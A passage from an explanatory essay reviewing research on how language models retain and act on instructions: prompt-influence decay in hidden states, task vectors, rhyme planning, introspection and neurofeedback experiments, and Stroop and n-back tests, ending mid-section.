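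Xiang used 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds: a sentence and the same sentence with one word changed, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Each pair had eight continuations, and Xiang kept the part of the difference common to all eight. This shared part shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the distance from the prompt. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.5 if $\alpha$ is 1 (the rate of pure dilution at long distances) and 0.78 if $\alpha$ is 0.36.

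| Decay exponent $\alpha$ | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

(The names include the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts: 160 million in the smallest model and 1.5 billion in the largest. An untrained model has random ones.)

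Surprisingly, training makes the prompt's effect fade faster. Between 16 and 1,024 tokens, an exponent of 0.36 leaves about 22 percent of the difference between prompts, and an exponent of 0.66 leaves about 6 percent. The rate hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as the difference made by changing one word (exponents of 0.70 and 0.69), though it started larger.

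Relay explains why the untrained models forget slowly. The first token after a 200-token prompt gives the prompt nearly all its attention, and later tokens can pick up the prompt's content from that one. Xiang describes this with a simplified model in which attention is uniform:

$$D_l(i)=D_{l-1}(i)+g_l\cdot\frac{P+D_{l-1}(1)+\cdots+D_{l-1}(i)}{P+i}$$

Here $D_l(i)$ is the difference at the $i$-th later token after layer $l$, as a fraction of the difference within the prompt, and $g_l$ is how strongly the layer passes on what its attention collects. $D_0$ is zero because nothing has reached the later tokens before the first layer. With a 200-token prompt, 20,000 further tokens and $g_l=1$, the difference is 0.010 after one layer and 0.065 after two. Direct reading alone would give 0.020 after two layers, so one round of relay more than triples the difference.

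More layers allow more rounds, but each round adds at most a factor of about $\ln i$, while dilution divides by $i$. Xiang proves that the difference in a transformer with $L$ layers eventually shrinks at least as fast as $P(\ln t)^{L-1}/t$, under conditions that most current designs probably meet. This limit matters little for trained models because it applies only when $t$ is far larger than $Pe^g$, where $g$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, $g$ is typically 17 or 18, which puts the limit at hundreds of millions of tokens even for a short prompt. The evidence about trained models therefore comes almost entirely from the exponents in the table.

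### How much is relay?

Xiang also split what each attention layer adds into a direct part, read from the prompt, and a relay part, read from the continuation. In the last layer of untrained Pythia-160m, relay made up 97 percent of the squared difference that remained after about 1,000 tokens. That share was 88 percent after 512 training steps and 53 percent at the end of training. Relay began to weaken between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens.

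The 53 percent is unreliable because the two parts partly cancel in the trained model, so neither is a good guide to their sum. Suppose the direct part is 10 and the relay part is −8, and further on they are 5 and −4.5. Each part has shrunk by about half, but their sum has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Something like this happens in the last layer, where the direct part has an exponent of 0.41 and the relay part 0.23, while the sum has 0.63. Xiang concludes that only the sum is reliable after training. We can say that relay dominates in an untrained model and that training weakens it, but not how much of a trained model's memory of its prompt depends on relay.

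The attention weight on the prompt doesn't show how much information a head gets from it, because a head can put a lot of weight on a token that carries very little. Trained models often give heavy weight to the first token and to punctuation, which Xiang found to carry no information specific to the prompt. Such tokens are called attention sinks. Weights on the prompt also don't capture relay at all. In Pythia-160m, they predicted the rate of forgetting only for a short stretch of training, around steps 512 to 1,000.

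### Would an instruction fade like this?

These results come from a single-author preprint and cover small models and continuations of at most about 2,000 tokens. None of the models in the table had been trained to follow instructions, and the prompts were not instructions. The passages that followed were unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were of little use to the models.

When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuation, the prompt faded more slowly in the later layers of trained Pythia models, but shuffling had no effect on untrained Pythia-160m. This may be because coherent text gives a trained model something more relevant to attend to, an explanation Xiang offers but did not test. If what a model keeps depends on relevance, "Always reply in French" should fade more slowly than a stray sentence about the weather, because it bears on every reply.

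In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on larger models, three of which had been trained to follow instructions. They had each model write short poems about animals, then fed it the same poems after a different prompt and compared the probabilities it gave each token under the two prompts. Some of the new prompts reworded the request for a poem, while others asked for an opinion of the poem.

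In Llama-3.1-8B, which had no instruction training, the fitted difference for one pair of writing and rating prompts falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. The same fit puts the long-run difference anywhere between 0 and 0.017, so we can't tell whether the prompt's influence would disappear. In two of the three instruction-trained models, Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the task continued to have a clearly larger effect than rewording it, and the two curves did not converge. The third, Mistral-7B-Instruct, behaved more like Llama. Instruction training may therefore help a model retain its instructions, but the test covered only 100 tokens, which is short.

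### Condensed instructions

Later tokens could use an instruction more easily if the model first condensed it. Two papers found that models do something like this with worked examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model can compress a set of examples into a single vector, which then steers its answer to a new question. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to a few attention heads and found that it could trigger the task in unrelated text. How these vectors form and work is still unclear, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it.

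Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They summed the average outputs of the 20 attention heads that most helped the model answer correctly, then inserted the resulting vector while the model processed a question with no instruction. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. Most of the heads differed from those that mattered for worked examples; in the Llama-3.1-8B models, only 4 of the top 20 were the same.

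These vectors come from the last token of the prompt. They show that the model has a compact form of the task when it is about to answer, but it could have built that form only then. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier point in the prompt. Their instructions included "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color", followed by the name of an animal. They copied the hidden state at the instruction's final full stop into a run that contained the animal but no instruction, and the model ranked the right answer higher. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the model must have condensed the instruction before it reached the animal.

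Copying the states from two layers together helped more than the two separate gains combined. One instruction had two sentences, a question about whether an animal can fly and a request to print "yes" or "no". The full stop after the first sentence had more strong connections to the answer than the final full stop did. Apparently the model condensed the task as soon as it was complete. Models without instruction training also formed these condensed states, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that instruction training lets the states select the right processing later.

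This is good evidence that a model doesn't work out the whole instruction afresh at every token, but weaker evidence for relay. The full stop is one of the instruction's own tokens, so a later token that attends to it still reads the instruction directly, in condensed form. The tasks were also simple, and the question came straight after the instruction.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), by contrast, reports that models stay sensitive to a task throughout the context but build representations that can be transferred elsewhere only when they are about to use them. However, the experiments mostly transferred one token's state at one layer. If layers work best in combination, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues found, this method could miss a representation that was already there.

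*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared hidden states under 20 system prompts in 17 instruction-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona and format changed the states in the middle layers a great deal. Safety instructions changed them no more than a minimal prompt did, which Usama and Chang think explains why users can so often get around them. But a safety instruction, like any triggered instruction, may have no effect until a harmful request arrives, or training may already have taught the model the same rule. The large effect of persona and format instructions suggests that some standing instructions shape processing well before the output, but it doesn't show whether they do so by direct reading or relay.

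### What survives in the text

Giving both prompts the same continuation removes the text route. To study that route, Xiang let Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m write freely and trained a classifier to predict, from the words in a short stretch of output, which of two prompts the model had been given. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language 81 percent of the time for Qwen and 84 percent for Pythia, where chance is 50 percent. It could no longer distinguish prompts that differed only in a detail, in phrasing or in genre.

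Yet when the continuation was the same, the language of the prompt faded from the hidden states almost as fast as a single changed word (exponents of 0.65 and 0.69 in the last layer of Pythia-160m). The prompt probably sets the language of the first few words, and the model then continues in the language of the text so far. The evidence is thin, as it comes from three scenes with 32 continuations per prompt. The classifier also used only word counts from 8 or 32 tokens at a time, which would reveal the language at once but might well miss the genre.

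The text route works much better for some instructions than for others. Each reply in French gives the model an example to follow in the next. "Never mention our competitors" produces no such examples, because a reply that obeys it looks like any other reply. A triggered instruction produces none until the trigger comes, so 39 replies without a complaints number would, if anything, make the model more likely to leave it out of the fortieth.

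### Restating the instruction

A model can also repeat the instruction itself in the text it generates. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and if they restate a constraint there, the answer can draw on a recent copy. The evidence from 2025 mostly suggests that this does not improve instruction following.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. Reasoning tended to help with formatting and exact wording, but it tended to hurt when the model focused on content and overlooked a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke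 one.

They also found that models usually attended less to the constraints while answering if they had reasoned first, and that in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the drop was larger where reasoning had impaired instruction following. Dilution could explain this, but the measure covered only the constraints in the original prompt, so a model reading its own restatement of them would also have scored as inattentive. If dilution fully explained the impairment, longer reasoning should make it worse, but they found no meaningful relation with length. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), however, reports that longer reasoning impaired instruction following in three other models.

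Poor results with reasoning don't show that restating is useless, because models often reason without restating every constraint. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to name a fashion company, put the name in double angle brackets and repeat the request before answering. Without reasoning, it didn't repeat the request. With reasoning, it followed both rules, although its reasoning had mentioned only the brackets. (The reasoning also settled on the name "Cipher", but the answer was "Thread".) Restating the rule about repeating the request therefore can't explain why the model followed it in this case.

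A better test is to change the reasoning deliberately. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) did this by inserting guidance into the reasoning of four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models then followed IFEval constraints more reliably, even when the prompt already repeated the constraints as a reminder. So the content of the reasoning can improve instruction following, and its place in the text may matter too. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the loss in Claude 3.7 Sonnet was small, so current reasoning models may not have the same weakness.

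### Trained dispositions

The weights are the same in every conversation, so they can't store that this particular customer should get French, but they do determine how the model interprets that instruction. Davidson and colleagues found that their instruction vectors worked much better in models that had further training after the initial stage, and that both supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and preference optimisation (training on which of two responses people prefer) contributed. They could also use a vector from a chat model to steer the corresponding model that lacked this further training. A learned disposition to act on instructions can therefore make reading them directly more effective.

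Dispositions can also work against an instruction. In Xiang's free-writing test, 4 to 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations per scene changed language, mostly to Chinese, which Xiang calls the model's dominant mode. This corresponds to reading the word in a Stroop task instead of naming its color. If a model is polite when instructed to be, its training alone may explain the politeness, just as a person may answer a congruent Stroop item correctly without using the goal.

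### Which routes count as maintenance?

Relay is the best candidate for proactive control, because it can make the goal active before the reply begins. But the trace must carry the instruction's content. Xiang measured a difference in hidden states between two prompts, and hidden states can differ without containing anything the model could act on.

A model that reads the instruction directly recovers it each time rather than maintaining it. This can still be close to proactive control if the model attends strongly to the instruction at every token, like the receptionist who rereads her sheet before every word. A condensed instruction is easier to reread, but the model still has to recover it each time.

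The text route maintains the behaviour but can lose the goal. Earlier replies in French keep the next one in French, but they don't contain the instruction to always use French, and one long reply in English would start to make English more likely. A restated constraint puts the goal itself back into the text, much as a person repeats a phone number to keep it in mind. If the model restates the constraint regularly, this is a form of maintenance, but if it does so only when a question brings the constraint up, it is reactive.

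Trained dispositions resemble habits, and one useful example is the habit of consulting the system prompt. They are present whether or not anyone has given the instruction, so they are not a form of maintenance.

The evidence that models maintain an instruction by relay across thousands of tokens is weak. Training seems to reduce relay in small models, and nobody has yet measured how much relay contributes over such distances in a large chat model. The evidence is stronger that models combine rereading a condensed form of the instruction with continuing the text they have already written under it.

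## Do models prepare before the moment of use?

Proactive control often involves preparing for a particular event as well as keeping a goal active. For a language model, preparing would mean computing something at one token that is useful only at a later one.

Researchers have found several kinds of advance preparation in language models, but not all of them involve control by a goal. For each experiment, we can ask whether the model held a goal or only some content, how many tokens it held this for, whether what it held survived distraction, and whether this changed what the model wrote.

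### Useful now or only later

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways the hidden state of an earlier token can help at a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help at the current token but is likely to help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something that helps predict the next token and also happens to be useful at later tokens.

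When the travel assistant writes "Bonjour", the information that the reply is in French is a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict the next word and can be reused for later ones. While the model reads the customer's English hotel description, the same information doesn't help predict the next English word, so carrying it along would be pre-caching.

Both leave information about the future in the hidden states, so finding such information doesn't tell us which occurred. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models with no incentive to pre-cache. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which for text is a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The same parameters act at every token, so the total adjustment is a sum:

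$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at token $j$, and $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$ is how that loss changes with the parameters as used at token $i$. The terms with $j=i$ train the model to predict the next token. The terms with $j>i$ train it to process token $i$ in a way that helps later. Wu and colleagues dropped these later terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier tokens, but it isn't trained to make them more useful for later predictions.

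They first tried this on an artificial task in which pre-caching ought to help. The model receives random numbers one at a time. At some steps it only has to repeat the current number $x$, but at others, chosen at random, it has to give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small model will struggle to compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one when its number arrives. When 30 percent of steps required the sum, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03. (Always answering zero gives 1.26.)

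The ordinary model also did far better when only 1 percent of steps required the sum, with a loss of 0.096 compared with 1.10. At that rate, about 90 percent of the sines are never needed, since $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. The model was clearly preparing, but it did so at every step, whatever the input. This is closer to a habit than to preparation in response to a cue.

The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

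Repeating this test on a current chat model would require retraining it, which is expensive. The evidence from larger models instead comes from examining and changing their hidden states.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet can choose the last word early and write towards it, or start the line and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

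The researchers broke the model's hidden states into features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they added "green", it ended the line with "green". The same kind of change had no effect at other tokens, so the choice of rhyme depended on the features at the line break.

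Even so, an early choice of the last word would be of little use if it didn't affect the words leading up to it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested for such an effect with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the hidden state at token $t$ affects the last layer at that token and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

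$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each word also corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, so researchers can replace one word with another without changing the rest.

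The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had changed a word that came before it, much as the shopper turns down the late meeting because she already has the groceries in mind.

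This is a single example, and not all models work this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they tested whether the rhyme depended on those states by replacing them, they found that it did only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line up to about layer 30, and on the line break in later layers.

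The other models presumably go back to the first line when they need the rhyme, which would be reactive control. Someone who had only read out the hidden states would have counted them all as planners.

*What's the plan?* (2026) concludes that implicit planning is more widespread, and universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. It reports that researchers can change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by steering, which usually means adding a vector to the model's hidden states. The two results may be compatible, because a small model could follow a planned rhyme that a researcher inserts even if it doesn't rely on one of its own.

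### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A rhyme is part of the text the model is writing, so planning it doesn't require holding anything separate from the task. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to distinguish holding a thought from planning the text. He asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, he told them not to think about the word.

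Lindsey measured how closely the hidden states at each token of the copied sentence pointed in the direction that represents aquariums, and compared this with the directions for unrelated words. When told to think about aquariums, every model represented the word more strongly than the unrelated words, and more strongly than when told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had disappeared by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the copied sentence. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still there at the last layer.

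In 16 randomly chosen examples from Opus 4.1, the word's representation was unsteady, often rising sharply at a few tokens with no obvious pattern to which ones.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) examined two models that produce both text and images, using a method that turns hidden states into pictures. The researchers asked the models to copy neutral sentences while thinking about an object. In Show-o2, 97 of the 105 hidden states that gave a picture of the right object were at the word "the". In HunyuanImage-3.0, 12 of 13 were at the final full stop. The object almost never appeared when the researchers left out the instruction to think about it. Perhaps the object appears at these tokens because they need little other processing.

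Gaps like these don't by themselves rule out maintenance, as Panichello and colleagues' work with monkeys showed. In a model, a later token can attend to whichever earlier token carries the thought. But nobody has shown that the thought passed from one token to another in these experiments. The model could have retrieved it directly from the instruction at each token.

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar design with the J-lens. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several middle layers was "orange". Words such as "thinking" and "focused" also appeared. In the last layers, the top result was instead the rest of "crookedly".

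In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence about a painting. At the same token, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the instructions, so the model did the calculation as it copied, rather than just repeating a word it had been given.

### Control or priming?

Even if a model ignored an instruction to think about aquariums, the mention of aquariums could make it represent them, which would be priming rather than control.

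Lindsey tested whether positive and negative wording alone could explain the difference between "think" and "don't think" instructions. The test used prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", each followed by the request to copy a sentence. The difference between these was much smaller or absent, so the models were responding to the instruction itself.

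Gurnee and colleagues found that the target almost never appeared without an instruction, appeared on a substantial share of trials when they told the model to think about it, and appeared less often when they told the model to ignore it. They also found that a bare mention could have almost as much effect as an instruction to focus. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order, with a concept most recoverable when the prompt only mentioned it, somewhat less when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far less when the concept was absent.

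If mentioning a concept activates it nearly as much as the instruction to think about it, and the instruction not to think about it activates it less than either, much of the control in these experiments may consist of reducing the activation of a concept the prompt has already primed. In that case, the difference between "think" and "don't think" is real evidence of control but weak evidence that the model actively holds the concept in mind. The arithmetic result is harder to explain as priming, because the prompt never mentions the answer.

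Another possibility, which Lindsey acknowledges, is that a model told to think about aquariums may prepare to write about them, and its hidden states may reflect that intended output. He tried to prevent this by telling the models that they didn't need to write anything about the word. Even if this explanation is right, the result could still be evidence of proactive control, because preparing an output and then holding it back is still preparation, much like getting ready to press a button during the blank interval of the AX-CPT.

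### Control without a named concept

Priming can't be the explanation if the prompt never names what the model has to control. In several studies, researchers have tried to avoid naming it by adapting neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 example sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. Each sentence had a label of 0 or 1, based on the model's own hidden states when it processed that sentence. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

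When the model wrote its own sentence, its hidden states moved in the requested direction. This isn't surprising, since a model that has learned that label 1 goes with kind behaviour can write a kind sentence. In the stricter version, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence, so the model couldn't shift its hidden states by choosing its words. The effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. It generally increased with depth and model size, but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell sharply at the last layer.

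Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) objected that the examples still reveal what the label means. The model might plan a kind sentence, and its hidden states might reflect that plan even though the researchers had substituted another sentence. So Aoki and colleagues removed the examples and had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. They gave the models a score from 0 to 100 after each turn and told them to maximise it, without saying what it measured.

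On neutral sentences, the measure drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positive hidden states, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across all models and datasets, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the right direction, but every difference was less than half a standard deviation. Nineteen of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fixed-sentence test with ten models and 42 different scores, again comparing against random scores. Seven models showed no control. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the score differed by at most 2 points on a 100-point scale between instructions to raise it and instructions to lower it.

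These are good reasons to doubt that models can discover an unnamed direction in their hidden states and then keep those states aligned with it. They are weaker evidence about instruction following, because an instruction states what the model should do. When the prompt names the concept, control seems to be common. Baldelli and colleagues cite a study by Kowalski et al. (2026) in which almost every model made a concept easier to detect when told to think about it while copying a sentence.

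### What an instruction changes before the answer

A model that prepares to follow an instruction processes the text after the instruction differently. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Claude the same short passage after one of two questions, which asked for either the next word or its part of speech. Neither question named a concept to think about.

The passage called for an adjective, and the model answered both questions correctly. When the question was about the next word, "adjective" didn't appear in the J-lens anywhere in the passage, but related words appeared at three tokens when the question was about the part of speech. The passage was identical both times and the model had not yet begun to answer, so the question before it must have changed how the model processed the text. We would expect this from proactive control, although the effect appeared at only three tokens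 in a short passage.

The J-lens also helps show which tasks depend on such words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages, each in a language that the prompt never named, and replaced the language's name in the hidden states. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

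They describe continuing the text as automatic and naming the author as flexible, and argue that only flexible tasks rely on a small shared "workspace" of words that the model is ready to say. By analogy with theories of human consciousness, the workspace makes its contents available to many different processes. (They take no position on whether models have experiences.)

Once the travel assistant has written several replies in French, it may continue in French automatically and no longer need the word "French" in the workspace. Switching to French after a long English message may still require that word, because the recent text favours English. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test an instruction that conflicts with the language of the text.

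The J-lens is also limited as a way to find goals, because it detects only single tokens and selects directions by their effect on the model's output. It can detect "French", but it might miss a rule such as "Always reply in French". Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

### Goals, content and distraction

| Experiment | Goal or content? | How long? | Distraction? | Changed the output? |
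|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of sines | Content, prepared by habit | Ten steps | Other numbers in between | Yes, much lower loss |
| Rhymes | A word chosen to satisfy a rule | One line | None | Yes, including one word before the rhyme |
| Thinking while copying | A named concept, or a sum to work out | One sentence | Copying unrelated text | No sign of it in Opus 4.1 |
| Fixed sentence, unexplained score | A stated goal, but no stated content | Up to 50 turns | Repeating the sentence | Not possible, since the text was fixed |
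| Question before a passage | Content that suits the question | A short passage | Reading the passage | Not tested separately |

In most of these cases, the model prepares content, such as a particular word. Planning "rabbit" serves the goal of rhyming but is distinct from that goal, just as having a finger ready on the target button in the AX-CPT is distinct from the task's rule. Once a model has prepared the word, it might no longer need the rule. These experiments would probably also fail to detect a model that, like the receptionist, keeps a rule in force without preparing any particular word.

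The best evidence for something like a goal comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-lens during those conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Here a general principle affected what the model did without anyone asking about it. But the principle came from training, so this doesn't show that a model can hold an instruction from its system prompt in the same way.

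The positive results also cover short stretches of text. The fixed-sentence sessions lasted much longer but showed little control to maintain. Copying a sentence about a painting is also a mild distraction from thinking about oranges, because nothing in the sentence competes with that thought. Having the model think of oranges while copying several thousand tokens about lemons would be closer to a Stroop task and would help show how long the thought lasts.

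## Language models on tests of cognitive control

Researchers have given language models the Stroop task, the AX-CPT, a card-sorting test and a memory test called the n-back. Models that have to answer immediately usually do badly once the list or conversation gets long. The reason is harder to determine, because a wrong answer can come from losing track of the goal, misunderstanding the task or having difficulty identifying the colours.

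### The Stroop task with long lists

In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two chatbots from 2024, pictures of up to 40 words. They asked the models either to read the words or to name the colours they were printed in.

When every word clashed with its colour, the models' accuracy fell steeply as the lists grew. According to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent with 20 words and 24 percent with 40. People stay at about 95 percent in tests lasting up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

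The models could apparently see the items well enough. They read the words almost perfectly, according to the paper's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. They also named colours almost perfectly when strings of X replaced the words, Patel tells Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. They had trouble naming the colour when the coloured item was a word.

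Lists that mixed matching and clashing words were harder still. Accuracy on the clashing items fell to nearly zero, and heise's *Stroop effect* puts it at 0 percent with 40 words. A model that guessed would get some of these right, so a score of zero means that the model was reliably giving some other answer. Patel says it was reading the words. (Dolan gives 1 percent for GPT-4o with 20 or 40 words and 10 percent for Claude with 40. These are lower than the press release's figures for lists in which every word clashed, and are probably the scores for mixed lists.)

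People also show more interference when only some of the words clash, presumably because they prepare less. A language model may do so for a different reason. The correct answer to a matching item is the printed word, so after several matching items the model's output looks like reading aloud. If the model continues that pattern, it will read the next word too.

This collapse is not evidence that models use reactive control. A clashing word should trigger reactive control, so a system that was good at it would still name the ink colour. The models showed neither kind of control on long lists. Patel blames the lack of any mechanism that gives a rule priority "from the outset, proactively". In the abstract, Patel also mentions a failure to increase control as interference rises, which sounds more like a failure of reactive control.

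Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer architecture, but a few models failing one task is weak evidence for that. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data. In September 2025 the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. Developers have since replaced those models too.

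GPT-5 did the task perfectly in its "Thinking" mode when it wrote and ran a program. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision so they can't read the words. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model resists reading. But if a user only wants the colours, running a program is a good way to apply the same rule to all 40 items.

Given a picture of ten colour words printed in clashing colours and no instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop task and tried to name the colours, but still got three of the ten wrong. This is a little like goal neglect, in which people understand what a task requires but fail to do it.

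### Sliding from 2-back to 1-back

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study concluded from this task that GPT-3.5 has a working-memory limit of about three items, similar to that of people. Hu and Lewis (2024) questioned that conclusion in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* by testing GPT-3.5 and seven open models.

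Each model received instructions, a worked example of 24 letters and then 24 new letters. For each new letter, it had to name the earlier letter and say whether the two matched, so that Hu and Lewis could see which letter it had picked. The table shows how often four of the models picked the right one.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
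| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

All the letters were still in the text, so the models had not lost any of them. Qwen 1.5 14B gave 1-back answers from the start. It also assigned them higher probability than the correct answers, and it failed to get two short examples right in a row even after ten rounds of correction. In a person, we would attribute these errors to misunderstanding the task rather than to poor memory.

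Gemma 2 27B began the 2-back task correctly but gave more and more 1-back answers, which became more common than 2-back answers about halfway through. The instructions and worked example were in its context the whole time, so this is a small case of instruction drift.

Hu and Lewis suspected that Gemma's own errors were making it more likely to give 1-back answers. To test this, they wrote its first several answers for it. The more 1-back answers they supplied, the more often Gemma gave 1-back answers afterwards, but supplying correct 2-back answers had much less effect. If Gemma had only been copying the preceding pattern, both kinds of answer should have had about the same effect. More likely, Gemma already tended towards 1-back answers, and each error strengthened that tendency.

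Llama 3.1 70B mostly kept to the task, although its accuracy on 3-back fell gradually. On 10-back it still found the right letter 57 percent of the time, and 72 percent when the prompt began with worked examples of every easier version. So transformers do not all drift on this task to the same degree.

Accuracy also rose considerably, even in the weakest models, when Hu and Lewis had the models write out the last few letters before each answer. They didn't count this as the same test, since people would not have time to recite the letters.

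*Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on the n-back task were more accurate where they attended more to the letter *n* places back. Hu and Lewis found the same in the Qwen models. The attention head that focused most on that letter gave it an average of 72 percent of its attention in the strong Qwen 2 72B, compared with 39 percent in Qwen 1.5 14B. But in Llama 3.1 70B, which did best of all, no head gave it more than 9 percent. We therefore can't tell from attention weights alone whether a model is using an earlier item.

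### Opposite verdicts from card sorting

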